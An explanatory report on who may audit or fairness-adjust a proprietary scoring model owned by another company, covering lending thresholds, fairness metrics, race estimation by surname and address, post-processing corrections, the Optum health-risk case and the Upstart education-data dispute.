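# Auditing and Fairness-Adjusting Proprietary Models Owned by Someone Else: Who May Change the Outputs, and Who Answers for Them

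## The parties, the ways to change an output, and how fairness is measured

Banks, employers, police forces and advertisers often make decisions about people using a statistical model that another organisation built and keeps secret. Auditing such a model means testing it from outside for unequal results between groups, such as men and women or Black and white applicants. Fairness-adjusting it means changing its scores or decisions to reduce that inequality, without changing the model itself. Work that a bank once did with its own loan officers is now split among several organisations, and it is often unclear which of them may change a result and which must answer for it.

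### One loan, four organisations

Suppose a woman applies to a bank for a $10,000 loan. The bank licenses its scoring model from a software company, the model owner, which trained it on records of past borrowers. The company holds the training data, the code and the weights, the numerical settings that training produced. The bank is the user, or deployer. It sends the company the applicant's income, debts and payment history and gets back a score of 0.81, the estimated chance that she will repay. A separate firm, the adjuster, has built a correction that moves scores up or down to narrow the gap between groups. The adjuster sees the scores and some indication of each applicant's group, but nothing inside the model. An auditor sends in test applications or reviews past decisions and reports what it finds, but changes nothing. An auditor is called a monitor if an agreement or court order appoints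 it to test repeatedly over a period and make recommendations.

The owner and user of a model may be two departments of one company, as when a large bank builds its own model. Scantamburlo, Baumann and Heitz (2023), in *On Prediction-Modelers and Decision-Makers*, distinguish the party that predicts from the party that decides, and observe that different people, departments or companies often fill the two roles. They argue that a prediction by itself is neither fair nor unfair, because only a decision grants or refuses a loan, so the decision-maker has the final responsibility for fairness. US credit law also holds the decision-maker responsible. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 (ECOA) forbids "any creditor" to discriminate against an applicant, so a bank must answer for a score it uses even when it cannot inspect how the score was made.

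### Where an output can change

The bank turns the score into an answer by means of a threshold, the score above which it approves. Scantamburlo and colleagues derive the threshold from the bank's own finances. Let *p* be the chance of repayment, α the profit if the customer repays, β the loss if the customer defaults, and γ what the bank could earn by putting the money elsewhere. A bank that maximises expected profit approves when

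*p*α − (1 − *p*)β > γ, that is, when *p* > (β + γ) / (α + β).

With a profit of $1,000, a loss of $4,000 and an alternative return of $200, the threshold is 0.84, and the bank refuses the applicant with 0.81. If charging more interest raises the bank's profit to $1,500, the threshold falls to about 0.76 and the same applicant gets the loan, although the model has not changed. A decision rule that is fair at one threshold may not be fair at another, so an owner who does not know the bank's threshold cannot vouch for the bank's decisions.

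The threshold is one of five places where somebody can step in.

| Point of change | What changes | Need for the owner's cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The records from which the model learns, for instance by giving some of them more weight | Yes |
| Training objective | The goal of training, with a fairness term beside accuracy | Yes |
| Added correction | An amount added to or taken from the finished score | No, if the adjuster has scores and group data |
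| Threshold | The score at which the user approves, flags or returns a match | No, if the user sets it |
| Human override | The answer in a single case | No |

Computer scientists call changes to the training data pre-processing, changes to the training objective in-processing, and changes to a finished model's scores or decisions post-processing. Caton and Haas (2020) point out in *Fairness in Machine Learning* that post-processing needs only the predictions and information on group membership. It can therefore be used in the common case where only the owner has access to the model's internals. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) notes that a vendor may retrain on its own schedule, or supply predictions through an interface that doesn't show how the model was built. A bank that wants different training data can only ask the vendor for it. The *General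 Post-Processing Framework for Fairness Adjustment of Machine Learning Models* (2025) sets out an added correction for such proprietary models.

Even so, the bank is less independent of the owner than it appears in the table. To choose thresholds that satisfy a fairness condition at the least cost, the bank has to know how scores are distributed within each group, and whether a score of 0.81 means the same chance of repayment in every group. Scantamburlo and colleagues list both among the things the model's builder must hand over, and conclude that a bare black-box model is generally not enough. A bank with a long repayment history and good customer data could estimate both itself, but a new lender could not. A loan officer can override the model without anything from the owner, but works case by case and can widen a gap between groups as easily as narrow it.

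### What an outsider can see

Black-box access means that an outsider can choose inputs, send them to the model and see the outputs, but nothing else. An auditor with this access can submit a thousand applications and compare approvals by group, or change one detail, such as the postcode, and see whether the decision changes. If the model returns a raw score rather than only a yes or no, the auditor can also see how narrowly an applicant missed approval.

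Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, describe the levels above this. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities behind an answer. White-box access gives the auditor the whole system, including its weights, and allows experimental retraining. Outside-the-box access covers material about the model, such as documentation, source code, training data and internal test results. The levels are not strictly cumulative, since an auditor with full access to the weights may never see the training data. Definitions also vary between papers. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) counts source code and training procedure as part of white-box access. It argues that every audit should have at least black-box access, because this yields direct evidence about the particular system under test.

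Casper and colleagues worry more about what that minimum misses. A model can pass simple statistical tests for discrimination and still rely on biased reasoning. A developer who knows the tests can also tune the model's answers on the test cases without fixing the fault. Researchers have since run experiments on how much the extra access helps.

Owners have reasons to refuse auditors access to a model's internals and training data. A credit model's design and data may be the company's main asset, protected as a trade secret, and the training records contain the finances of real borrowers. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* notes that stronger access brings an auditor closer to being able to rebuild the system from scratch. Casper and colleagues take the danger of leaks seriously but do not think it settles whether auditors should get access. They describe an intermediate arrangement,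 "de facto white-box" access, in which auditors run any analysis they like on the owner's system but cannot take the weights away. If that works as described, the risk of copying is a reason to control how auditors get access, and a weaker reason to deny it. The arrangement does less to protect borrowers' privacy, which depends on who sees the training data.

### Measuring the gap

The measure that US lenders and employers use most is the adverse impact ratio (AIR), one group's rate of favourable outcomes divided by the comparison group's rate. If a bank approves 45% of Black applicants and 60% of white applicants, the AIR is 45/60, or 0.75. Equal rates give 1. Under the "four-fifths rule", which US government agencies wrote into hiring guidelines in 1978, a ratio below 0.80 calls for a closer look. Some fair-lending analysts prefer a threshold of 0.90. Neither threshold settles a legal case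 by itself. The ratio can also obscure large differences in refusal rates when a lender approves nearly everybody. Approval rates of 90% and 98% give an AIR of 0.92, which passes both thresholds, although the first group is refused five times as often.

The AIR does not depend on who would have repaid. Equalized odds requires that groups have equal approval rates among people who would repay, and equal approval rates among people who would default. Calibration requires that a score mean the same thing in every group, so that about 81% of the applicants with a score of 0.81 repay in each group.

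These conditions conflict when the groups' base rates differ, that is, when a larger share of one group would repay. Take 100 applicants from group A, of whom 80 would repay, and 100 from group B, of whom 60 would. A lender with perfect foresight approves exactly those people. It satisfies equalized odds and calibration, but its approval rates are unequal, with an AIR of 0.75. Real models make mistakes, so suppose instead that the lender approves 90% of those who would repay and 20% of those who would default in each group. Equalized odds still holds. The lender approves 76 people from group A and 62 from group B, for an AIR of 0.82. But 95% of its approved borrowers in group A repay, against 87% in group B, so calibration fails. When base rates differ, a lender can combine equal approval rates with equalized odds only by approving people who would default at the same rate as people who would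 repay, which defeats the purpose of having a model. Somebody therefore has to choose which conditions to meet, and Scantamburlo and colleagues give that choice to the decision-maker, since the builder of a model seldom knows enough about the setting to make it.

### Treatment and impact

The law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected attribute, a characteristic such as race, sex or age on which the law forbids discrimination. Disparate impact means that a neutral practice harms one group more than another without sufficient justification. For decades Regulation B, the regulation under ECOA, covered both. Under its commentary, disparate impact depended on whether a practice fell disproportionately on a protected group, whether it met a legitimate business need, and whether the lender could reasonably meet that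 need as well by less harmful means. The last criterion led to the search for a less discriminatory alternative, a model that serves the same need with a smaller disparity.

A lender can correct disparate impact in a way that looks very like disparate treatment. Suppose our bank, with its AIR of 0.75, keeps the threshold of 0.84 for white applicants and lowers it to 0.78 for Black applicants. Scantamburlo and colleagues cite proofs that separate thresholds for each group are the most profitable way to meet several fairness conditions, including equal approval rates. But they are legally risky, because the bank would now approve a Black applicant with a score of 0.81 and reject a white applicant with the same score, solely because of race. A correction that uses race during fitting but not when scoring applicants is harder to classify legally.

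In April 2026, the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued a final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), that removed the effects test from Regulation B. The bureau argued that the Act's text refers to discrimination "on the basis of" a characteristic, not to the effects of a practice. It added that directly considering a protected attribute when evaluating an application would typically be disparate treatment, and that fear of disparate-impact liability pushes lenders to balance their results by race. Opponents replied that the bureau had offered no examples of lenders doing so, and that a loan to one applicant does not take a loan from another. The bureau's concern applies to lenders who set separate thresholds for different groups, but much less to a lender who looks for a different model with a smaller gap between groups and never uses race in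 scoring.

The rule took effect on July 21, 2026, according to the law firm Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*. The Federal Trade Commission has also stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims, as Berry (2026) reported in August in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*. Lenders can still face these claims under some state laws and, for mortgages, under the Fair Housing Act, which the Supreme Court held in 2015 allows them. On October 29 the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community development corporations sued to stop the CFPB's changes, according to Rouzer (2026) in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*.

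### Testing for race without data on race

Every measure above requires the tester to know who belongs to which group, but often nobody does. In some fields the law forbids collecting data on race while also requiring fair treatment by race, and *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (2023) starts from this problem. Regulation B restricts what most lenders may ask. Mortgage lenders are the main exception, since federal law requires them to record race. Small-business lenders will also have to collect some data, but the CFPB has set the compliance date at January 1, 2028, and has dropped the finer racial and ethnic categories, according to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*.

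So testers estimate. The usual tool is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines two tables from the US census: how common a surname is within each racial group, and the racial make-up of each neighbourhood. For each group it multiplies the two figures,

P(race | surname, area) ∝ P(surname | race) × P(race | area),

and then scales the results so that they add up to 1. Say that 2 in 1,000 Black Americans and 0.5 in 1,000 white Americans carry a certain surname, and that a person with that name lives in an area 30% Black and 70% white. The products are 0.60 and 0.35, and the estimated chance that the person is Black is 0.60/0.95, or 63%. Real money has turned on such figures. The Justice Department and the CFPB reached a $98 million settlement with the car lender Ally Financial over racially biased lending, based in part on BISG, as *A calibrated BISG for inferring race from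 surname and geolocation* (2023) recounts.

The multiplication is valid only if surname and neighbourhood are unrelated within each racial group, which is not quite true. The census also often undercounts minorities, and its surname files leave out many rarer minority names, so BISG's errors correlate with race, as *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (2024) describes. According to figures in *STRATA* (2025), BISG misclassifies 15.1% of people in Florida voter records, including 99% of those in the "Other" category.

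An error rate of 15% can distort even an average over thousands of loans, because the errors need not cancel. Suppose half of a bank's applicants are Black and half are white, and their surnames and addresses are no help in predicting race, so BISG assigns each a 50% chance of being Black. The bank approves 45% of the Black applicants and 60% of the white ones, so the true AIR is 0.75. An analyst who counts every applicant as half Black and half white will find an approval rate of 52.5% for both groups and an AIR of 1.00. This example is extreme, but the problem is general. Fair-lending analysts commonly either weight people by their probabilities in this way or assign each person to a group once the probability passes a cut-off. Under realistic assumptions, neither method converges on the true disparity as the sample grows, as the review of earlier proofs in *Principled Frequentist Estimation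 of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (2025) explains. In small-business lending, Greenwald and colleagues (2024, cited in *STRATA*) found that errors in estimated race biased the measured approval gap by up to 43%.

BISG is still widely used, and *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) traces its path from health research into official fair-lending audits. BISG's legal status is now also uncertain. Several commenters on the 2026 rule asked the CFPB to confirm that lenders may keep using such estimates to check their own compliance. The bureau declined, saying the necessary guidance would be too detailed for a regulation.

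## Adding a fairness correction to someone else's model

A bank that cannot retrain a bought model can still change how it uses the model's scores. It can set a separate threshold for each group, or use a second model to add a correction to each score. These methods need different data, and either can fail because of problems that only the model's owner can fix.

### A threshold for each group

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, showed how to fit such thresholds without knowing anything about the model. Fitting them requires a sample of past cases with each person's score, group and outcome. After that, each new decision requires only a score and a group. They also proposed equal opportunity, a weaker condition than equalized odds. It requires equal approval rates across groups among people who would repay, and sets no condition for those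 who would default.

Equal opportunity is fairly easy to reach. Suppose our bank uses a threshold of 0.84 and approves 70% of the white applicants who would repay but only 50% of the Black applicants who would. It can lower the threshold for Black applicants until it approves 70% of those who would repay, raise the threshold for white applicants until their rate falls to 50%, or adjust both thresholds to reach a rate in between. Each shared rate has its own pair of thresholds, and the bank picks the most profitable pair.

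Equalized odds is harder, because the thresholds have to match approval rates across groups both among people who would repay and among people who would default. Hardt and colleagues solve this by randomizing some decisions. Suppose the bank approves 80% of repayers and 20% of defaulters in group A, but 60% and 20% in group B. No rule that starts from these decisions can make group B's results as accurate as group A's, so the bank has to make group A's results worse. It can refuse a random 27% of the group A applicants it would have approved and approve a random 7% of those it would have refused, which brings group A to 60% and 20% as well. A lender would probably struggle to explain this to the customers it turned away. *Blackbox Postprocessing for Multiclass Fairness* (Putzel and Lee, 2022) points out that replacing the random choice with each applicant's more likely answer can restore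 the original decisions, as it does in this example.

Hardt and colleagues tried their method on credit scores whose formula they could not see. They used 301,536 TransUnion scores from 2003, which the Federal Reserve had used in a report to Congress. They worked only from the size of each group and group-level summaries of scores and defaults. They imagined a lender that makes money on customers with at least an 82% chance of not defaulting, and compared its profit under several rules with the most it could earn by setting thresholds for profit alone.

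| Rule | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|
| One threshold for everybody | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | 80.2% |
| Equal approval rates | 69.8% |

Equalized odds costs the lender so much because its decisions must be as inaccurate for every group as they are for the group whose repayment the score predicts worst. The percentages are more useful for comparing the rules than for estimating a real lender's losses, because Hardt and colleagues counted a person as defaulting after missing payments on any account for 90 days, which happens far more often than default on a particular new loan.

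For an American lender, separate thresholds also carry the legal risk described earlier. A single threshold for everyone avoids that risk, and users can adjust it freely, as British police forces do with a face-recognition system they bought. But it gives users much less control over the gap between groups.

### A second model that corrects the first

The other approach borrows from a training method called adversarial debiasing, which also comes up in the case of the online lender Upstart. In that method, a second model, the adversary, learns to predict an applicant's group from the main model's score. If it predicts well, the scores differ systematically between groups. Each training step adjusts the main model's weights to lower its own prediction error and raise the adversary's. The step follows ∇*L*ₚ − α∇*L*ₐ, where *L*ₚ is the main model's error, *L*ₐ is the adversary's error, and α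 is the importance given to fairness. Only someone who controls the main model's training can use this method.

The *General Post-Processing Framework for Fairness Adjustment of Machine Learning Models*, which Léandre Eberhard and three colleagues published in April 2025, moves the same idea outside the model. The owner trains its model for accuracy alone and supplies scores Ŷ. The adjuster then trains a separate model *g*, which looks at the applicant's features *X* (income, debts and so on) and puts out an amount to add to the score. It chooses *g* to minimise

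*L*(Ŷ + *g*(*X*), Ŷ) + λ·*L*ₐ(Ŷ + *g*(*X*)).

The first term measures how far the corrected score, Ŷ + *g*(*X*), has moved from the owner's score. With squared error, it is the sum of the squared corrections, so it penalizes one large change more than several small ones that add up to the same amount. The second term, *L*ₐ, measures the unfairness that remains in the corrected scores, for example how well an adversary can tell the groups apart. λ sets how far the adjuster will move the scores for a given gain in fairness, and at λ = 0 the adjuster leaves every score unchanged.

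This formula uses the owner's score in place of real outcomes, whereas ordinary training compares predictions with what borrowers later did. That helps a lender, which never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. The adjuster does need the applicants' features, because *g* calculates the correction from them, and some data on group membership to measure the unfairness. These data can come from people other than those on whom the owner trained its model.

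| | Group thresholds | Fairness adjuster |
|---|---|---|
| Data for fitting | Scores, groups, outcomes | Scores, groups, features |
| Data at each decision | Score and group | Score and features |

Suppose two groups of equal size have mean scores of 0.60 and 0.50, and the adjuster lowers every score in the first group by *s* and raises every score in the second by *s*. The gap becomes 0.10 − 2*s*. If the adjuster measures unfairness by the square of the gap, it minimises

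*s*² + λ(0.10 − 2*s*)².

Setting the derivative to zero gives *s* = 0.2λ/(1 + 4λ). With λ = 1, the shift is 0.04, the group means become 0.56 and 0.54, and the gap falls from 0.10 to 0.02. With λ = 0.25, the shift is 0.025 and half the gap remains. The remaining gap is 0.10/(1 + 4λ), so no finite λ closes it completely.

For yes-or-no outcomes such as repayment, Eberhard and colleagues add the correction to the logarithm of the odds, which keeps the adjusted score between 0 and 1. Our applicant with a score of 0.81 has log-odds of 1.45. A correction of 0.25 raises them to 1.70, a score of about 0.85, which is above the bank's threshold of 0.84. The bank can see both her original score and the correction, so it knows that the adjustment got her the loan. A model trained jointly for accuracy and fairness would return only the final score.

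### How much accuracy the correction costs

Let ŷ be the owner's score for one person, *y* the true outcome (1 for repaid, 0 for defaulted) and *g* the correction. Expanding the squares shows that the correction changes the total squared error by

Σ*g*² + 2Σ(ŷ − *y*)*g*.

The first sum measures the size of the corrections. The second depends on whether the corrections add to the model's existing errors or offset them. If the corrections are unrelated to those errors, the second sum is close to zero, and in the example above the average squared error rises by 0.04², or 0.0016. If the model had been scoring the second group too low, raising that group's scores would undo some of the error, and the corrected scores could be more accurate than the originals.

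Eberhard and colleagues also compare the adjuster with a model that somebody trained for accuracy and fairness together. Call that model's score *h*. They prove that the adjuster's squared error exceeds the joint model's by at most

2Σ(ŷ − *y*)(*g* − (*h* − ŷ)).

The proof makes three assumptions: the two methods end up equally fair, the models are flexible enough to reproduce one another's outputs, and each training run finds its best available solution. Under these assumptions, the adjuster could have chosen the correction *h* − ŷ, which would have turned the owner's score into the joint model's. It chose *g* instead, so the total squared size of *g* must be no larger than that of *h* − ŷ. The bound follows in a few lines. It is small if the owner's model is very accurate, if the two methods make nearly the same corrections, or if the difference between their corrections is unrelated to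 the owner's errors.

This result gives an outside adjuster only limited assurance. The bound depends on the true outcomes *y*, so an adjuster without them cannot calculate it, and the method was meant for adjusters in that position. The assumption of flexible models is also hard to meet if the owner uses data the adjuster never sees, such as a credit file bought elsewhere. The bound covers error on the data used for fitting, not on future applicants.

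For ordinary linear regression, the two methods give exactly the same scores if all the models use the same features, no feature is a linear combination of the others, and the fairness term is convex (bowl-shaped, so any low point is the lowest). The errors of a least-squares regression are uncorrelated with every feature in it, so the squared distance from any other linear score to the true outcomes equals its squared distance to the owner's score plus a constant. Minimising one distance therefore minimises the other, and the adjuster does not need to see the outcomes. However, most commercial models are not linear regressions, and an owner may keep its list of features secret, so this result is mainly a reason to expect that the method can work.

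### Correcting without knowing the group

In the example with the two means, the adjuster knew each person's group and shifted the scores accordingly. A US lender can't do that openly. It may be able to use data on race to fit *g*, but when it applies *g* to an applicant, it has to rely on the other features.

Suppose the only useful feature is which side of town people live on. In the north live 80% of the higher-scoring group and 20% of the lower-scoring group, and within each group scores are the same on both sides. The adjuster lowers northern scores by *t* and raises southern scores by *t*. The gap between the groups shrinks by only 1.2*t*, because a fifth of each group moves the wrong way. With λ = 1, the best choice is *t* = 0.049. Scores move further than when the adjuster knew the groups, yet the remaining gap, 0.041, is about twice as large. Members of the lower-scoring group who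 live in the north lose almost five points, even though the correction is meant to help their group.

The adjuster could do nothing with this feature if equal shares of both groups lived in the north. In a completely segregated town, it could match the original result, but only because an address would reveal a person's race. Hardt and colleagues call features that give away group membership redundant encodings, and use them to explain why deleting race from a model's inputs doesn't make the model fair. These features also allow a correction to work without using race directly, so the more effective such a correction is, the more easily an opponent can argue in court that the lender is using race through a proxy.

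### What the experiments found

Eberhard and colleagues tested the adjuster on three public datasets that researchers often use for such tests. Adult has about 48,000 people and is used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, with sex as the protected attribute. German has 1,000 people labelled as good or bad credit risks, grouped by whether they are at least 26. COMPAS covers criminal defendants and is used to predict whether each reoffended within two years, with racial groups compared. The baseline was XGBoost, a widely used method that combines many small decision trees. They split each dataset into five parts, trained on four and tested on the fifth in turn, and repeated this with 50 random seeds. They searched for the value of λ that closed the gap between the groups.

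| | German | Adult | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, baseline | 70.55% | 80.36% | 66.29% |
| Accuracy, adversarial debiasing | 69.80% | 78.02% | 65.88% |
| Accuracy, adjuster | 69.77% | 77.95% | 65.84% |
| Fairness ratio, baseline | 0.82 | 0.00 | 0.70 |
| Fairness ratio, adversarial debiasing | 1.00 | 1.03 | 1.00 |
| Fairness ratio, adjuster | 1.00 | 1.05 | 1.01 |

The adjuster's accuracy was never more than 0.07 percentage points below that of adversarial debiasing, although it worked only on finished scores. Both methods were between half a point and two and a half points less accurate than the baseline. The baseline ratio of 0.00 on Adult means that the uncorrected model predicted a high income for practically no women. Few organisations would use such a model, so we can learn little from this dataset about correcting an ordinary commercial one.

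The paper describes these results as achieving "equalized odds (i.e. Disparate Impact = 1)", but those are different conditions. The ratio in the table is the adverse impact ratio. A lender can satisfy equalized odds with a ratio of 0.82, as in the previous section's example, and it can reach a ratio of 1 while wrongly refusing far more good payers in one group than in the other. The experiments therefore show equal rates of favourable predictions, but not whether the error rates are equal. Eberhard and colleagues list equalized odds among the measures for future work. Comparing error rates requires true outcomes, so extending the method to equalized odds would remove one of its attractions, that it works without them.

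The ratio also applies to only one cut-off, and the bank may use another. In the experiments the adversary was a simple logistic regression, which can detect that one group scores higher on average but not that its scores are more spread out. Suppose that after correction both groups average 0.75, but one has scores from 0.60 to 0.90 and the other has scores from 0.72 to 0.78. This adversary would find no difference between them. A bank with a cut-off of 0.84 would approve some of the first group and nobody from the second.

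### Whether a separate adjuster reduces conflicts of interest

Eberhard and colleagues write that their method lets separate entities optimise for accuracy and fairness, "potentially reducing conflicts of interest". They give the idea one sentence and do not test it in any experiment. One team built all three models and trained them with the same settings, which an outside adjuster would not normally know.

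Having a separate party correct a model for fairness has some merit. A company that sells a scoring model competes on accuracy, so its engineers have a reason to stop looking for a fairer version once more fairness would mean less accuracy. A separate adjuster has no scoring model to sell, so it lacks that incentive. Because the correction stays separate from the score, the bank can also hold the owner accountable for accuracy and the adjuster for the remaining fairness gap.

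But somebody still has to choose λ, and splitting the work does not make whoever chooses it neutral. If the bank chooses, the conflict of interest moves to the bank, which loses money on every approval that lowers its profit. If the adjuster chooses, its incentives depend on who hires it and for what. An adjuster paid to lift the adverse impact ratio above 0.80 has a strong incentive to do that at the lowest cost, without checking whether the people it moves over the threshold can afford their loans. The model's owner may also put less effort into collecting better data on the groups its model predicts badly if it knows that another firm will close the gap later.

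This last problem weakens an argument that Hardt and colleagues make for their own method. They write that under equal opportunity, the company that uses the classifier bears the cost of poor predictions for a minority group and can respond by investing in better ones. That makes sense for a bank that builds its own model, but a bank that buys one bears the cost without being able to improve the model. It can complain or buy from another seller, though with few sellers or a long contract even that may not help much. Separation probably makes it easier to see who did what, but it reduces the conflict itself only if whoever sets λ loses nothing when the gap closes.

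### Corrections that stop working

A correction that closes the gap in past data may not close it for new applicants. Putzel and Lee tested this with a version of the thresholds method that handles more than two outcomes, such as passing the bar exam on the first attempt, on the second, or not at all. They trained a model on each of four datasets and corrected its predictions so that every type of error would be equally common in both groups. When they fitted and measured the correction on the same people, the disparity fell to zero in all four datasets, and accuracy fell by at most five points. They then fitted the correction on 80% of the people and applied it to the remaining 20%.

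| Dataset | People | Disparity before | Disparity after, new people | Accuracy before | Accuracy after, new people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bar exam | 22,406 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 88% | 83% |
| Parkinson's disease | 5,875 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 93% | 82% |
| Cannabis use | 1,885 | 0.07 | 0.16 | 74% | 61% |
| Obesity | 1,490 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 78% | 41% |

The correction made predictions fairer only on the largest dataset. On the other three, it increased the disparity and made the predictions worse. Putzel and Lee attribute this to small samples. The method relies on estimates of how predictions, outcomes and groups are related, and a few hundred people in a category are too few to estimate this. With three possible outcomes and two groups, it has to set 18 probabilities, and for the obesity data, with five outcomes, it has to set 50. A yes-or-no loan decision with two groups needs only eight, so the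 correction should work better for a lender, but rare cases can still cause problems. If a lender had 2,000 past borrowers, of whom 5% belonged to a minority group and a tenth of those defaulted, it would have only ten people from whom to estimate how the model scores defaulters in that group.

How well a correction works also depends on the quality of the owner's model. Hardt and colleagues prove that if a score is close to the best possible one, their corrected version is close to the best possible fair one. But a buyer seldom knows how close the owner's model is. In Putzel and Lee's tests on artificial data, models that predicted a minority group's outcomes hardly better than chance often became useless after correction. For such cases, Putzel and Lee advise combining several methods, including changes to the training data and to the training itself, but a buyer cannot change either.

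The owner can also spoil a good correction by updating the model. In the earlier example, the groups had means of 0.60 and 0.50, and the fitted shift was 0.04. Suppose the owner releases a better version, in which the means are 0.57 and 0.53. If nobody refits the correction, it still takes 0.04 from the first group and adds 0.04 to the second, so the means become 0.53 and 0.57. The gap is as large as the new model's own, but in the opposite direction. The owner did nothing wrong and made its model fairer. The bank would discover the problem only if it tested again or the owner told it about the update.

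### When the model predicts the wrong thing

No amount of data helps if the owner trained the model to predict the wrong outcome. In *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) found such a case in American health care. Hospitals and insurers used a commercial risk score to find patients who needed extra care, such as attention from dedicated nurses. Patients above the 97th percentile qualified automatically, and a doctor decided for those between the 55th and 97th. The researchers had the model's inputs, its scores and the later health records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one large hospital, which is access outsiders rarely get.

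At the 97th percentile of the model's score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses, and white patients 3.8. The model predicted patients' costs, on the assumption that sicker people cost more. But Black patients received less care for the same illnesses, and cost about $1,800 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. The score predicted cost accurately for both groups but ranked Black patients too low for their level of need. The researchers calculated that without this bias, Black patients would have made up 46.5% of those who qualified automatically, instead of 17.7%.

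A fairness adjuster attached to this score would not have detected a problem. The average Black patient was at the 52nd percentile and the average white patient at the 50th, so an adjuster that equalised the averages would have lowered the scores of Black patients, who were sicker. The adverse impact ratio would not have shown a problem either. Black patients made up 11.9% of the sample and 17.7% of those who qualified automatically, which gives a ratio of about 1.6 in their favour.

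Hospitals could have used their health records to fit a lower threshold for Black patients on their own, with illness instead of cost as the outcome. That would have brought more Black patients into the programme, but patients within each group would still have been ranked by cost. Doctors could also override the score, but they did so sparingly. Of the patients enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with the 18.3% expected if patients had been enrolled at random at each score level.

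Fixing the model properly required a new prediction target, so the researchers went to the manufacturer. According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, the company confirmed the finding on its own data from more than 3.5 million patients. It then worked with the researchers on a target that combined cost with the number of active chronic conditions, which cut the bias by 86% on one measure. A news report in the AI Incident Database puts the reduction at 84% and names the company as Optum. Optum thanked the researchers but called their conclusion "misleading". According to Omar's *Unabashed Bias*, the manufacturer maintained that the model was accurate for its original purpose and urged the hospitals to ensure that underserved patients got effective care. The company was right that the model predicted cost well, but the hospitals were using it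 to find sick people and could not change what it predicted.

Recorded outcomes can also mislead when someone has already acted to change them. *Fairness in Risk Assessment Instruments* (Mishler, Kennedy and Chouldechova, 2021) examines tools that tell decision-makers who needs help, such as a school district assigning tutors. Suppose 40 of 100 minority students would fail without a tutor, 24 of them get one, and tutoring works half the time. The records then show 28 failures and count the other 12 students who needed help as successes. Among 100 majority students, 20 would fail without a tutor, 8 of them get one and 4 of those pass, so the records miss a smaller share of those in need. A tool that flags 80% of recorded failures and 10% of recorded passes in both groups satisfies equalized odds on these records, but it finds 66% of the majority students who need a tutor and only 59% of the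 minority students who do.

Mishler and colleagues therefore fit their correction to an estimate of what would have happened without help. Like Hardt's thresholds, it can be added to a proprietary tool, and once fitted it needs only the tool's output and the person's group. But fitting it takes detailed data about the people and about who got help, and the estimate is only as good as those data. They also point out that a judge or social worker who sees the fairer score can still decide as they like.

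### What the owner must hand over

Scantamburlo and colleagues list what a model's builder and the organisation that makes decisions with it must give each other. The decision-maker has to say what the model should predict, though in the health case the manufacturer had made that choice for its customers. The decision-maker also has to say which protected attributes matter, because the builder cannot supply figures by group without knowing them.

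In return, the builder must deliver the model and a report on its performance. The model should output probabilities. A yes-or-no output is of little use to a lender because the builder does not know the bank's profits and losses. A model that approves every applicant who is more likely than not to repay would accept many who fall far below our bank's threshold of 0.84. If the model outputs raw scores instead, the builder must add a calibration function, which converts each score into a probability of repayment.

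To make fair decisions, the bank needs this translation and the distribution of scores for each group. Suppose a score of 0.81 means an 81% chance of repayment for men but 86% for women. A bank that doesn't know this will turn away women who are better risks than some of the men it accepts, and a fairness correction will start from the wrong figures. Scantamburlo and colleagues expect the builder to take the distributions from its training data, but in US consumer credit the builder often has no record of race and can offer only estimates. A bank that applied separate translations to individual applicants would face the same legal trouble as one that used separate thresholds, though it could still use the translations to check the model.

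The bank could instead have the builder handle fairness by changing the training data or the training itself. The builder would then need to know in advance which fairness condition the bank wants and, if the condition goes into the training, how the bank will turn scores into decisions. The bank would also have to check with the builder whether its decisions were still fair each time it changed its threshold, as in the earlier example where it raised interest rates and lowered the threshold from 0.84 to 0.76.

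The list covers a model's initial handover but not later versions. A bank that relies on a correction would need its contract to require notice before each update, and new calibration and score distributions for every group, in time to refit the correction before the new version goes live.

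## The outside monitor of Upstart's lending model

Upstart is an American company that arranges personal loans online. Like the software company in the earlier example of one loan and four organisations, it owns the scoring model, while partner banks make the loans. From late 2020 to early 2024, the civil rights law firm Relman Colfax monitored the model under an agreement between Upstart and two of its critics.

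### The dispute over education data

Upstart's model uses information about an applicant's education as well as credit history. The company says this helps it lend to people with short credit records. In early 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center (SBPC), a non-profit group, tested how the education data affected prices. KPBS (2020) reported that the SBPC applied for dozens of loans as a fictional 24-year-old financial analyst in New York who earned $50,000 a year, changing only the college he had attended. The test required only black-box access through a public website.

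A graduate of Howard University, a historically Black institution, would pay $3,499 more over five years than an otherwise identical graduate of New York University, according to the Student Borrower Protection Center's *New Report Finds Educational Redlining Penalizes Borrowers Who Attended Community Colleges*. WSHU (2020) reported that the loan was for $30,000 and that a graduate of New Mexico State University-Las Cruces, which has many Hispanic students, would also pay more.

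The test showed that an applicant's college affected the price, but not how. Five Democratic senators asked Upstart, and its answer appeared in the Senate Banking Committee's *Use of Educational Data to Make Credit Determinations*. Upstart sorted colleges into eight groups by the average admission test score of their incoming students, with 999 colleges in the lowest group and seven in the highest. An applicant's price therefore depended partly on other people's test scores. Upstart said its model approved more minority borrowers, but the senators objected that it had compared the model with a hypothetical one built for testing, when it should have compared Black and Hispanic applicants with similar white applicants.

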